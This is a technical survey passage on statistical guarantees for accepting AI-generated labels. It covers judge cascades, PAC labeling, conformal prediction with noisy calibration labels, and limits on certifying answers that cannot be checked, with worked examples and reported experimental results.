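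Jung and colleagues also needed a better uncertainty score. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot replies, they measured how often a judge was more confident in a right verdict than in a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 46% using the probabilities of Mistral-7B, a small open model, and 64% for GPT-4. They then prompted each judge several times, each time with examples of past human choices, and averaged the results, which raised the figure to 63% for Mistral-7B and 72% for GPT-4.

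The full method arranges the judges in a cascade from cheap to expensive. Mistral-7B judges each pair first, GPT-3.5 judges the pairs on which Mistral-7B is not confident enough, and GPT-4 judges the rest. If GPT-4 isn't confident enough either, the pair gets no verdict. Jung and colleagues set a separate threshold for each judge, using the calibration items that the cheaper judges left undecided and a failure probability of δ/3. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates, so it can exceed α only if at least one of theirs does. The probability of that is at most 3 × δ/3 = δ.

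They tested the cascade on pairs of summaries from the TL;DR dataset over 1,000 random splits, with 500 calibration items, a target of 90% agreement with people and δ = 0.1. The judge models are now several generations old, but the results still show what calibration adds.

| Method | Acceptance rate | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all verdicts accepted | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence of at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
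| GPT-4, threshold with under 10% errors on the calibration items | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the binomial bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Treating GPT-4's confidence as accurate missed the target in more than half of the runs. Choosing the threshold by the observed error rate on the calibration items also missed it in more than half, because the observed rate is too low about as often as it is too high. The cascade reached the target in 90.8% of runs, in line with δ = 0.1, and accepted almost as many pairs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bound, since the cascade also had two more judges.

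Another of their experiments, on conversations from Chatbot Arena, bears more directly on weak supervision. GPT-4 agreed with people on 77.8% of the pairs. A cascade of three weaker models, without GPT-4, reached 80% agreement in 90.8% of runs while accepting 68.3% of the pairs, at about an eighth of GPT-4's cost. Filtered labels from weak judges can therefore match human judgments more often than unfiltered labels from a stronger judge. The accepted pairs also tend to be less contentious. In a separate check on this dataset, an average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority on accepted pairs, compared with 82% on rejected ones.

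The theorem assumes that the calibration pairs come from the same distribution as the pairs to be judged, so it does not cover calibrating on replies from known chatbots and then judging replies from new ones. When Jung and colleagues tried this, their success rates still stayed above 90%.

### PAC labeling

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, June 2025) proposed a method that does not need this assumption. Its guarantee also has a different target, the error rate of the whole dataset, in which experts label every item that the gate rejects. The labels are "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that this error rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ.

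Let L(u) be the number of wrong supervisor labels with an uncertainty score of at most u, divided by the number of items in the pool. If the experts make no mistakes, L(u) is the dataset error rate when the gate accepts every label up to u. Let u* be the lowest score in the pool at which L(u) exceeds the target α. In a pool of 10,000 items, a 5% target allows 500 wrong labels, so u* is the score of the 501st wrong label in order of uncertainty. The developer would like to accept every label below u* and send the rest to experts, but finding u* exactly would require knowing all the errors, so PAC labeling estimates it from a sample.

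1. Draw items at random from the pool and have experts label them.
2. For each score u that occurs in the pool, count the sampled items that have a score of at most u and a wrong supervisor label. From this count, compute an upper bound on L(u) that holds with probability 1 − δ.
3. Starting from the lowest score, find the first u whose bound exceeds α. This is the threshold.
4. Have experts label every item at or above the threshold, and keep the supervisor's labels below it. Where experts have already labelled a sampled item, their label can replace the supervisor's.

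Suppose the experts label 500 randomly drawn items, with α = δ = 0.05. The exact binomial bound is at most 5% as long as no more than 16 of the items have wrong labels and fall at or below the threshold. The estimated dataset error rate is then at most 16/500 = 3.2%, which leaves a safety margin of at least 1.8 percentage points. All 500 items count towards the bound, including those the gate rejects, so certifying a dataset error rate takes fewer trusted labels than certifying an accepted-label error rate of the same size.

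The proof relies on L(u) being monotone, meaning that it never falls as u rises, because a higher threshold adds supervisor labels and removes none. The error rate among accepted labels is not monotone, since it falls when a looser threshold adds mostly correct labels. Because L(u) is monotone, every threshold up to u* meets the target, so the method fails only if it chooses a threshold above u*. It stops at the first bound that exceeds α, so it can pass u* only if the bound there is at most α. Since L(u*) is greater than α, that bound would be too low, which happens with probability at most δ. Because u* does not depend on the sample, the guarantee depends only on this one bound, and δ does not have to be divided among the bounds even if the method computes 10,000 of them.

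### Exchangeability by random sampling

Candès and colleagues treat the items, the correct answers, the supervisor's labels and the uncertainty scores as fixed. Chance enters only when the developer draws the sample, so the probability 1 − δ is over the draws of the developer's own random number generator. The sampling procedure ensures exchangeability, which could be an assumption about where the data came from in the methods of the previous sections.

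The guarantee is no weaker when the pool mixes easy and hard subjects or comes from a biased collection process. Candès and colleagues compare the method to a risk-limiting audit, which also collects enough checks to meet a quality standard set in advance.

The guarantee still assumes that the experts are right. If they are sometimes wrong, it only limits how often the dataset's labels differ from the ones they would have given. The experts also have to label every sampled item, including the hard ones. The guarantee applies only to this pool, so new items require a new sample.

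Random draws from the pool ensure exchangeability for the other gates too, but the guarantees still differ. Selection with guaranteed risk and Trust or Escalate bound the gate's long-run error rate, which the share of errors in a small batch can exceed by chance. PAC labeling bounds the share of errors in the dataset itself.

### What a 5% dataset error rate permits

Suppose 40% of the labels in a dataset come from the supervisor and 60% from experts who make no mistakes. All the errors are then in the supervisor's part. At a dataset error rate of 5%, the share of wrong labels in that part can be

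0.05 / 0.40 = 12.5%

If the gate accepts supervisor labels for 4,000 items in a dataset of 10,000, a 5% error target for the whole dataset allows 500 of those labels to be wrong, or 12.5%. The fewer supervisor labels the gate accepts, the larger the share that can be wrong, and if they make up only 5% of the dataset, they can all be wrong. Lowering the dataset target to 2% would reduce the 12.5% to 5% only if the gate still accepted 40% of the pool, but a stricter target makes it accept less.

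If the developer discards the rejected items because experts are too expensive, a 5% error guarantee on the whole dataset allows 12.5% of the labels the student trains on to be wrong.

The experiments by Candès and colleagues show how large the difference can be. They used a target of 5% with δ = 0.05 and ran each test 1,000 times. GPT-4o was the supervisor for the text tasks and stated its own confidence in each answer. The last column of the table is 5% divided by the acceptance rate.

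| Task and supervisor | Wrong before the gate | Acceptance rate | Dataset error rate (95th percentile of runs) | Wrong labels permitted among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles, GPT-4o | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% | 36% |
| Headlines on global warming, GPT-4o | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% | 18% |
| Misinformation, GPT-4o | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% | 28% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 59.6% | 4.7% | 8% |
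| ImageNet v2, ResNet-152 | 35.3% | 39.1% | 4.7% | 13% |

The method met its target on all five tasks and saved between 14% and 60% of the expert labels. But on the misinformation task, the target allowed a higher error rate among the accepted labels than GPT-4o had across all its labels. Keeping a random 18.1% of GPT-4o's labels would have given an average dataset error rate of 3.4%, already within the target. On political bias, random selection would have given 5.2%, just above the target. GPT-4o's stated confidence therefore contributed little to the savings on these two tasks. ResNet-152's score was much more useful on ImageNet, where keeping a random 59.6% of the labels would have made 12.9% of the dataset wrong.

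Candès and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule that sends an item to experts whenever the model's uncertainty is at least 10%. The rule exceeded the 5% target on two of the five tasks, with dataset error rates of 10.1% for the global warming headlines and 7.1% for misinformation. They also replaced their bound, which is valid for any sample size, with a normal approximation. This let them accept slightly more labels, but the 95th percentile of the error rate rose above 5% on every task, to as much as 5.9%.

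With better scores, the method could accept more of the supervisor's labels. Adjusting GPT-4o's confidence by the political leaning of each article's source raised the acceptance rate on the bias task from 13.7% to 16.7%. Adding a second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raised it to 42%, although Claude alone allowed only 8%. To combine the two models, Candès and colleagues used labelled examples to train a router, a small model that chooses between them for each article, together with a new uncertainty score. Because the accepted labels made up a larger share of the dataset, the permitted error rate among them fell from 36% to 12%.

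### HyPAC and the cost of labelling

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) extended PAC labeling to three sources: a fast language model, a slower model that reasons before answering, and people. One uncertainty score and two thresholds determine who labels each item. The fast model labels the items with the lowest scores, the reasoning model those in the middle, and people the rest. The method chooses the pair of thresholds that makes labeling cheapest, among those for which the upper bound on the dataset error rate is within the target.

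With a 5% target and two small Qwen3 models, HyPAC cut the cost of labelling the mathematics problems in MATH-500 by 78.5% compared with having people label them all. PAC labeling saved 70.9% with the fast model and 67.2% with the reasoning model. On the programming tasks of HumanEval+, HyPAC saved 86.5%, while PAC labeling saved 62.1% with the fast model and 75.3% with the reasoning model. On the general-knowledge questions of MMLU-Redux, adding a third source of labels made almost no difference, as HyPAC saved 49.4% and PAC labeling with the fast model saved 49.0%.

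These savings leave out the calibration set. For MATH-500, Zeng and colleagues used 300 of the 500 problems for calibration, had human labels for about 270 of those, and measured the saving on the other 200. Over all 500 problems, the saving would be about 36% at best. In a much larger pool, the calibration set would be a smaller share of the items, so the overall saving would be closer to 78.5%.

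The savings also depend on the price of a human label, which Zeng and colleagues set equal to the price of 32,768 tokens of model output, the longest answer they allowed. If a human label costs far more than that, the price of tokens hardly matters, and there is little reason to use the fast model when a more accurate one is available.

The guarantee is also less secure than that of PAC labeling. The proof assumes that the reasoning model is at least as accurate as the fast one at every level of uncertainty. The method then tests pairs of thresholds from loosest to strictest and stops at the first that passes, the reverse of the order in Trust or Escalate. Each overly loose pair therefore gets a separate chance to pass by luck, so the total probability of failure can exceed δ. Testing a fixed sequence of pairs from strictest to loosest and stopping at the first failure would prevent this.

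In the main experiments, the average error rate was below 5% on all five datasets, but this doesn't show that 95% of runs met the target. Those experiments used the normal approximation, and Zeng and colleagues report that the 95th percentile of the error rate on MATH-500 sometimes exceeded the target under that approximation. Their main theorem bounds the long-run error rate, but for the labels in an actual batch they prove a weaker bound that depends on the batch's size. At a 5% target and about 90% confidence, the weaker bound allows an error rate of 6.2% in a batch of 10,000 items and 13.7% in a batch of 200, the size of their MATH-500 test set.

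## The case that imperfect calibration labels are good enough

Conformal Labeling, Trust or Escalate and PAC labeling all treat the experts' answers as correct. Real annotators make mistakes and disagree, and for difficult tasks one specialist's opinion may be the best reference available. Defenders of imperfect labels argue that this rarely makes a method unsafe, because random mistakes in the calibration labels make the supervisor look worse than it is. The gate then rejects some acceptable labels but doesn't let more wrong ones through. On this view, a developer can calibrate on ordinary annotations and still trust the stated error rate.

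### Why noise usually raises the threshold

Einbinder and colleagues made the main argument for this view in 2022. A model usually gives a wrong label a low probability, so that label gets a high nonconformity score. Wrong labels in the calibration set therefore raise the conformal threshold and enlarge the prediction sets, which then contain the true label more often.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration labels are wrong at random and all 50 score above the threshold. With a 90% coverage target, about 100 of the 1,000 scores lie above the threshold, so only about 50 of the 950 correct labels score above it. The prediction sets then contain the true label for about 900/950 = 94.7% of items instead of 90%.

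Einbinder and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10H, which has 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on 2,000 photographs using one annotator's labels, and measured coverage of the majority label on the other 8,000. The single annotator disagreed with the majority on about 5% of the photographs. Coverage rose from 90% to about 93%. It probably stayed below 94.7% because people tend to mislabel ambiguous photographs, where the model also gives the wrong label a fairly high score.

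They also proved that coverage survives one simple kind of noise. Suppose that, with probability ε, an annotator replaces the true label with a random one of the K classes. Take a prediction set that holds the j likeliest classes for an item, and let P be the probability that it contains the true label. P is at least j/K, because the likeliest classes have at least a proportional share of the probability. The set contains the annotator's label with probability

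(1 − ε)·P + ε·j/K

This is a weighted average of P and a number no larger than P, so the set contains the annotator's label no more often than the true label. A threshold that covers 90% of the annotators' labels therefore covers at least 90% of the true labels.

The proof requires a model that ranks the classes in the right order for every item. A weak supervisor doesn't do this on the items it systematically gets wrong. Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, replace this requirement with the weaker condition that the model tends to give each class lower scores on items that belong to it than on items that don't. They concede that it is unclear how to check this condition in practice.

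### When noise lowers coverage

Noise makes the method more cautious only if it tends to raise the scores. In simulations with ten classes and 5% wrong labels, Einbinder and colleagues found that random mistakes raised coverage to about 94%, above the 90% target. Mistakes between classes that a good classifier also confuses had a similar effect. But when they relabelled items from the rarest class as the most common class, coverage fell below the target. They note that this can happen in medicine, where annotators may label the few abnormal cases as normal.

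For example, suppose 12% of scans are abnormal and annotators label half of these as normal. A poor model might give every scan a score near 0 for "normal" and near 1 for "abnormal". With correct calibration labels, 12% of the scores are near 1, so a 90% coverage target puts the threshold near 1 and every prediction set contains both labels. With the annotators' labels, only 6% of the scores are near 1, so the threshold stays near 0. Every set then contains only "normal", which misses every abnormal scan and gives 88% coverage.

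Einbinder and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the noisy labels differ in distribution from the true ones, some score function gives lower coverage with the noisy labels than with the true ones. The proof uses the same construction as the example, with a score of 0 for the labels that annotators use too often and 1 for all others. Calibrating on noisy labels therefore can't guarantee coverage for every score function. Einbinder and colleagues consider such cases adversarial and unlikely in practice, and conclude that users should feel safe ignoring the noise. But such a case seems more plausible for the scans, because a model trained on labels from the same annotators could easily learn to call everything normal.

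They also looked for the most damaging noise by taking calibration items that the model had got wrong and relabelling them with the model's own answer. When 5% of the labels were wrong in this way, coverage fell to between 85% and 87%, depending on the score. A checker that makes the same mistakes as the supervisor produces this kind of noise. Wrong labels can't lower coverage by much more than their share of the labels, so a developer who knows that at most 5% are wrong can aim for 95% coverage to get 90%. The paper's formula for this adjustment adds the noise rate to α where it should subtract it, apparently by mistake. Raising the target enlarges the sets, and it stops working once the noise rate reaches α.

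### What a noisy checker does to a gate

A gate needs to know only whether each label is right or wrong. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on a share e of the accepted labels, and a checker gives the wrong verdict with probability η, whether or not the label is right. The checker then marks this share of the labels as wrong:

measured error = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η

If e is 5% and η is 10%, the measured error is 4.5% + 9.5% = 14%. About two thirds of the apparent errors are correct labels that the checker misjudged.

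The measured error exceeds the true error by η(1 − 2e), which is positive as long as the supervisor is right more than half the time. A gate that takes the checker's verdicts at face value will therefore overestimate the error rate and accept fewer labels. A developer who knows η can reverse the calculation:

e = (measured error − η) / (1 − 2η)

In the example, this gives (14% − 10%)/0.8 = 5%.

Without the correction, the gate may accept almost nothing. Even a perfect supervisor has a measured error of η, so a gate with a target at or below η can accept labels only by chance. In the worked example for Conformal Labeling, about 60 of the 99 calibration items would score below the threshold, and the gate could allow at most two known errors among them. A checker with η = 10% would mark about six of those 60 as wrong even if all of them were right.

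PAC labeling tolerates noise better because it divides the errors by the size of the whole pool. With a perfect supervisor, η = 10% and a 5% target, it could accept up to half of the pool, before allowing for the safety margin. But the experts would then label the other half, and if they also got 10% of those labels wrong, 5% of the labels in the whole dataset would be wrong.

The formula assumes that the checker makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Let f be the share of right labels that it marks as wrong and m the share of wrong labels that it marks as right. The measured error is then e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f. If the checker never rejects a right label but misses half of the wrong ones, the measured error is 2.5% when the true error e is 5%. Noise is safe to ignore only if the false alarms, (1 − e)f, at least equal the misses, e·m. This condition is easier to meet when the supervisor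 is accurate, because the checker then has few wrong labels to miss and many right labels to reject by mistake.

### SCOPE's test with flipped preferences

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measured how much random noise degrades a gate. As in *Trust or Escalate*, the supervisors are language models that compare two texts. SCOPE asks the model twice, once with the texts in each order, and averages the two probabilities. Uncertainty is highest when the average is 50%. The method then picks the loosest threshold at which the number of errors among the accepted calibration items, plus one, is at most α times the number of accepted items.

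According to SCOPE's theorem, expected errors divided by expected acceptances is at most α for any judge. This can't hold in general. Suppose the uncertainty score is pure noise and the judge is wrong more often than α. The gate will still sometimes accept judgments by luck, and these will be wrong as often as the rest, so the ratio will exceed α. The proof treats a new item as interchangeable with the calibration items even after those items have determined the threshold. The experiments are therefore better evidence for SCOPE than the theorem is.

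To test robustness, Badshah and colleagues flipped up to 20% of the calibration preferences at random and left the test labels unchanged. They used four judges, three benchmarks, a target of 10% and 500 random splits. The table gives the acceptance rate for three of the twelve judge-benchmark combinations, with the error rate among accepted labels in brackets.

| Judge and benchmark | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 15% flipped | 20% flipped |
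|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, RewardBench | 98.2% (9.8%) | 81.6% (5.5%) | 15.4% (0.5%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Chatbot Arena | 58.4% (10.0%) | 33.1% (5.6%) | 6.4% (2.0%) | 0.9% (0.5%) | 0.2% (0.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | 24.8% (9.8%) | 5.9% (4.6%) | 1.5% (2.0%) | 0.4% (0.7%) | 0.1% (0.2%) |

The average error rate stayed at or below 10% in all twelve combinations. With 20% of the preferences flipped, the gate accepted at most 0.4% of any judge's verdicts. The lowest error rates probably reflect runs in which the gate accepted nothing and so made no errors.

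The independent-error formula predicts these results well. Random noise had the same effect as a stricter target than the one chosen. With 5% of the preferences flipped, a measured error of 10% corresponds to a true error of (10% − 5%)/0.9 = 5.6%, and the observed error rates were between 4.6% and 5.6%. With 10% flipped, the same measured error corresponds to a true error of zero, which no judge achieves.

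Badshah and colleagues regard this as the right way for a gate to fail, since it abstains instead of passing on unreliable judgments. Abstaining protects the training data, but a gate that accepts 0.2% of the pool leaves a developer with almost nothing to train on. Noise of this size is also realistic for preference labels. About 10% of annotators disagreed with the majority even on the Chatbot Arena pairs that Trust or Escalate accepted, so calibrating on one annotator per pair would make a 10% error target almost impossible to meet.

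One solution is to have more annotators check each label. If three annotators err independently at a rate of 10%, their majority verdict is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and a true error rate of 5% is measured as 7.5%, instead of 14% with a single annotator.

### Correcting for known noise

Subtracting the noise recovers the lost labels but removes the built-in caution. Suppose η is 8% but a developer believes it is 10%. A true error of 5% then measures as 12.2%, which the correction reduces to 2.75%. Overestimating the noise therefore makes the gate unsafe. Dividing by 1 − 2η also magnifies sampling error, by a factor of 1.25 at η = 10% and 5 at η = 40%.

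Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, apply the same idea to prediction sets. If annotators replace a share ε of the labels with random ones, then

noisy coverage = (1 − ε) × true coverage + ε × (average set size / K)

A developer can use the noisy data to estimate everything except the true coverage, then solve for that coverage and choose the threshold at which it reaches the target.

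With many classes, the correction makes the sets much smaller. Suppose 20% of the labels are random and there are 1,000 classes. Even if every set contains the true label, noisy coverage reaches 90% only when half of the random labels also fall inside the sets, which takes sets of about 500 classes. Penso and colleagues found this on ImageNet. Using one common score, their sets held an average of 17 classes with clean calibration labels, 503 when they ignored the noise, and 21 with their correction.

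Their guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ and requires a safety margin that depends on the number of calibration items. With 25,000 images and δ = 0.001, the margin was 1.9 percentage points. With 500 images it would be 13.7 points, which would raise a 90% target above 100% and put every class in every set. The correction without a margin came close to 90% coverage in their experiments, but it has no finite-sample guarantee.

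This method requires knowing ε and assumes the wrong labels are spread evenly over the classes. Penso and colleagues also give a version for uneven noise, which requires a full table of how often annotators give each label for each true class. The table must be invertible, meaning one can work back from the noisy labels to the true ones.

Sesia and colleagues start instead from the probability of each true label given the annotator's label. For each class, they compare the share of items truly in the class that score below the threshold with the same share among items that annotators put in the class. The difference is how much noise raises or lowers coverage for that class. They estimate it from the noisy data and adjust the threshold to cancel it. The developer doesn't need to know the exact probabilities, because a confidence region for the inverse of the probability table is enough.

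Because this guarantee holds within each class, it would protect the abnormal scans in the earlier example. But it requires a safety margin that grows with the number of classes. When Penso and colleagues ran a comparison with 20% noise, the method of Sesia and colleagues produced sets of about 1.5 labels on a ten-class problem but included all 1,000 classes on ImageNet.

Both corrections assume that an annotator's chance of error depends only on the item's true class, but annotators usually make more mistakes on hard items. *Robust Conformal Prediction Using Privileged Information* (2024) accounts for this with information that is available for the calibration items but not for new ones, such as how long an annotator spent on each item. The method calibrates on the intact labels and gives more weight to those from groups where intact labels are rare. If 30% of hurried labels and 90% of careful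 ones are intact, each intact hurried label counts three times as much as an intact careful one.

This approach doesn't need a table of confusions between classes, but the developer must know which calibration labels are corrupted, and the extra information must explain why. The guarantee also requires the true probabilities of corruption, although coverage stayed above the target in experiments with estimated ones. *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2026) shows that the method can remain valid even with poor estimates of these probabilities. The paper adds a second method that needs no weights because it replaces corrupted labels with imputed ones while preserving their uncertainty. It then combines the techniques into a procedure that is valid if at least one of its component methods is.

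### The price of knowing the noise

Someone has to measure a checker's error rates, and that usually takes trusted labels. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, calculated when this is worth the effort. They wanted to estimate how often a language model answers exam questions correctly, either by having people check a random sample of its answers or by having a second model judge them and correcting for that model's mistakes. The correction uses the two error rates f and m:

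e = (measured error − f) / (1 − f − m)

People have to verify some right and some wrong answers to estimate f and m. If the checker barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, 1 − f − m is close to zero, and small errors in the estimates of f and m become large errors in e.

Choi and colleagues had each of eight models judge the other seven, which gives 56 pairs. The corrected judge needed fewer human labels than direct checking in only six pairs on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting for its mistakes would take four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. In the best pair, GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, the correction saved about 31% of the labels. These figures exclude the work of finding enough wrong answers to estimate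 m, which is considerable when the model being judged is accurate. A developer could spread this work over many pools by using the same checker on all of them, provided that its error rates stay the same from one pool to the next.

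## The case that no certificate exists where answers cannot be checked

Every method described so far needs some trusted labels, if only to measure how often a checker is wrong. Sceptics object that these labels are missing for tasks nobody can check, which is where weak supervision matters most. They conclude that no statistical method can certify answers to such tasks, and that any stated error rate depends on an assumption. Short proofs support much of this position, and some of the limits apply even when developers have trusted labels.

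### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a supervisor answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gives an uncertainty score for each answer, and nobody can check the answers. Suppose also that the questions, answers and scores are identical in two worlds, but every answer is right in one world and wrong in the other.

In the second world, every label the gate accepts is wrong. The accepted-label error rate is 100% if the gate accepts any label and, by convention, zero if it accepts none. Its expected value therefore equals the probability that the gate accepts any label. A gate that guarantees an expected error rate of at most α must keep this probability at or below α.

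The gate's decisions depend only on the questions, answers and scores, which are the same in the first world, so it behaves the same way there. With α = 5%, it rejects every label of a perfect supervisor in at least 95% of runs. No gate does better than one that accepts the whole pool with probability α and otherwise accepts nothing, regardless of the data. For a guarantee that must hold in a single run with probability 1 − δ, the same argument limits the probability of accepting anything to δ.

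A supervisor that is always wrong is far-fetched, and a developer may have a fair idea of how often theirs is wrong. This helps less than one might expect. Suppose the supervisor errs at a rate μ, and its errors have nothing to do with the questions or the scores. Whichever labels the gate picks, a share μ of them will be wrong on average, so

expected accepted-label error rate = μ × P(the gate accepts anything)

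The gate can then accept something in at most α/μ of runs. With μ = 40% and α = 5%, that is one run in eight. If μ is below α, the developer can accept everything without a gate.

To do better, the developer has to know how strongly low uncertainty scores correlate with correct answers. The developer can estimate this from a trusted sample, but without one has to assume it.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves a related result about calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When the only reference is one unreliable annotator, different combinations of true answers and annotator mistakes can produce exactly the same data. The paper gives two such combinations, under which the same model has calibration errors of 1/8 and 5/32. More data of the same kind would not show which value is correct.

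### Calibrating without labels

Several methods nevertheless claim to calibrate on unlabelled items. Flechsig and Pilz (2025), in *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data*, use the model's own answers in place of the missing labels. If the model is wrong at a rate β, they show that coverage is at least 1 − α − β. A short argument explains the bound. The prediction set contains the model's own answer with probability at least 1 − α, and that answer is wrong with probability β, so the set misses the true label with probability at most α + β. (Their published proof takes a different route through a comparison of thresholds that can fail in large samples, but the bound is correct.)

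This guarantee is weaker than what the developer already knows. Always giving the model's top answer has a coverage of 1 − β, with one label per item. In the paper's example, a model sorted people into four classes by sex and weight with about 88.7% accuracy. At a 95% target, the prediction sets covered the true class for 95.1% of people with labelled calibration data and 86.8% without it. Without labelled data, the probability threshold for including a class was 0.575, so no set could contain more than one class, and some were empty. The sets therefore couldn't be right more often than the model's top answer. Even this guarantee requires knowing β, which the paper estimates from labelled data.

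*Split Conformal Classification with Unsupervised Calibration* (2025) instead weights the possible labels of each calibration item so that the calibration set becomes statistically indistinguishable from the training data. This removes the need to label a separate calibration set, but the training labels have to be correct.

Checking each label against a model trained on the others also fails to find wrong labels when errors are common and systematic. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document dataset with 400,000 labels, explains that a model trained on labels with such errors learns the mistaken convention and becomes confident in the wrong labels. The audit concludes that establishing the error rate takes human review.

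### When a check only narrows down the answer

On some tasks, a check rules out some answers without identifying the right one. A medical test might leave four possible diagnoses, for example. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Inference with Weak Supervision*, asked what calibration can achieve with such partial labels. For each calibration item, the developer knows only a weak set W, which always contains the true label but may contain others. Let C be the prediction set for a new item. They define two kinds of guarantee:

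- Strong coverage means that C contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. This is coverage in the usual sense.
- Weak coverage means that C contains at least one label from the new item's weak set with probability at least 1 − α.

Both must hold for every distribution in which the weak sets contain the true labels. Their theorem states that a method calibrated only on weak sets can have strong coverage only if

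average over items of [the smallest value of P(C contains y) among the labels y in W] ≥ 1 − α

where P is the probability over calibration samples. On average, then, even the label in W that the method includes least often must enter the prediction set with probability 1 − α.

The inequality follows from extending the two-worlds argument to more worlds. In one possible world, the true label for each item is the member of W that the method includes least often. The weak sets are unchanged, so the method behaves as before, and its coverage in this world is the left side of the inequality. Strong coverage must hold in this world too, so the left side must be at least 1 − α.

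If every weak set contains at least L labels, the prediction sets must contain at least L(1 − α) labels on average, however many calibration items there are. If every weak set contains all four possible diagnoses and the coverage target is 95%, that minimum is 3.8 labels. For a yes/no question with no check at all, every weak set contains both answers, so the prediction sets must average at least 1.9 labels, and at most 10% of them can contain a single label. A gate that accepts only one-label sets would therefore accept at most 10% of the pool, and half of those labels could be wrong without violating the 95% coverage guarantee.

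Cauchois and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2024) therefore aim for weak coverage. Their method gives each calibration item the score of the best-fitting label in its weak set, then sets the threshold as in split conformal prediction. The usual rank argument applies to these scores, so weak coverage holds for any model.

Weak coverage is enough when any label in W will do, as when a shop wants to stock at least one shaving cream that each customer is looking for. The guarantee becomes ordinary coverage if W contains one label, but if W contains every label, it only limits how often the prediction set is empty. In a simulation with ten classes and a 95% target, the sets were up to three times smaller than those calibrated on true labels, but when the data were noisy, the sets contained the true label much less than 95% of the time.

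Training labels usually have to be right, so weak coverage is less useful for a gate. If W consists of all programs that pass a set of tests, weak coverage concerns passing those tests, and a program can pass them and still be wrong. The theory also requires W to contain the true label every time, so it does not hold if the checker sometimes rules out the right answer.

### No guarantee for each item

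Even with correct calibration labels, a developer can't get a useful distribution-free guarantee for every item. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves this for items that have no chance of occurring twice. If coverage must be at least 1 − α for each such item, every possible label must enter the item's prediction set with probability at least 1 − α. With four answer options and a 90% target, the sets contain at least 3.6 options on average.

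The cause is again that two worlds can produce the same calibration data. Suppose they differ only in the correct answers to one question and a tiny group of very similar ones. A calibration sample almost certainly contains none of these questions, so it would be the same in both worlds. The method therefore has to allow for either answer, and for every other possible answer too. Items that recur are an exception, because a developer can calibrate on their earlier occurrences.

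A natural compromise is to require coverage within every group that makes up at least a share g of the population. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that a crude way to achieve this is to lower the overall miss rate to αg, where α is the miss rate allowed within each group. Even if all the misses fall in one group of share g, its miss rate is then at most αg/g = α. Guaranteeing 95% coverage this way in every group of at least 10% requires 99.5% coverage overall. They prove, for numerical predictions, that no method can do essentially better, so the prediction intervals have to be very wide.

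Calibrating separately on groups chosen in advance still works, and Barber and colleagues extend this to overlapping groups, provided the family of groups is simple enough for the size of the calibration set. They measure the family's complexity by its VC dimension, the largest number of items from which the family can pick out every possible subset. If it is 2n + 2 or more for typical items, where n is the number of calibration items, a guarantee for all exchangeable data is again no better than the crude method. For example, if each item is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, as in many language models, and the groups are all the balls in that space, the VC dimension is 4,097, well above the threshold of 2,002 for 1,000 calibration items. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists further compromises, including separate guarantees for each label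 and guarantees weighted by a chosen function of the item. All of them require the developer to decide in advance which differences between items matter, but a supervisor's blind spots may involve other differences.

A similar limit applies to the ideal uncertainty score, the true probability that the label is wrong, given the item. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied confidence intervals for such probabilities. Suppose a supervisor has a 40% chance of being wrong on every item. From 1,000 trusted labels, a developer can estimate the overall error rate to within about 3 percentage points. But if the items don't recur, distribution-free 95% intervals for the error probabilities of individual items must have an average length of at least

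1 − 0.05/(2 × 0.40) = 0.94

on a scale from 0 to 1, and more labels can't shorten them. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows how much repetition would help. The intervals can become narrow if the number of distinct items is far below n², about a million for 1,000 labels, but not if it is far above.

Gates avoid this problem because they certify only an average over the accepted labels, which doesn't require knowing any single label's chance of being wrong.

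### How much a gate must reject

A bad supervisor also limits how many labels any gate can accept. Let μ be the share of the pool that the supervisor labels wrongly and a the share that the gate accepts. At most αa of the pool can be both accepted and wrong. The gate rejects a share 1 − a, so at most 1 − a of the pool can be both rejected and wrong. Together these must account for all the errors:

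μ ≤ αa + (1 − a)

Solving for the rejected share gives

1 − a ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

If a supervisor is wrong 40% of the time and at most 5% of accepted labels may be wrong, the gate must reject at least 0.35/0.95 = 36.8% of the pool. In a pool of 1,000 labels, 600 are right. A perfect gate would accept all 600 and up to 31 wrong ones, since 31/631 is 4.9%, and reject the other 369. More trusted labels or a tighter statistical bound can't lower this minimum. If the target instead applies to the whole dataset and experts correctly label the rejected items, the minimum is slightly lower, at μ − α = 35%.

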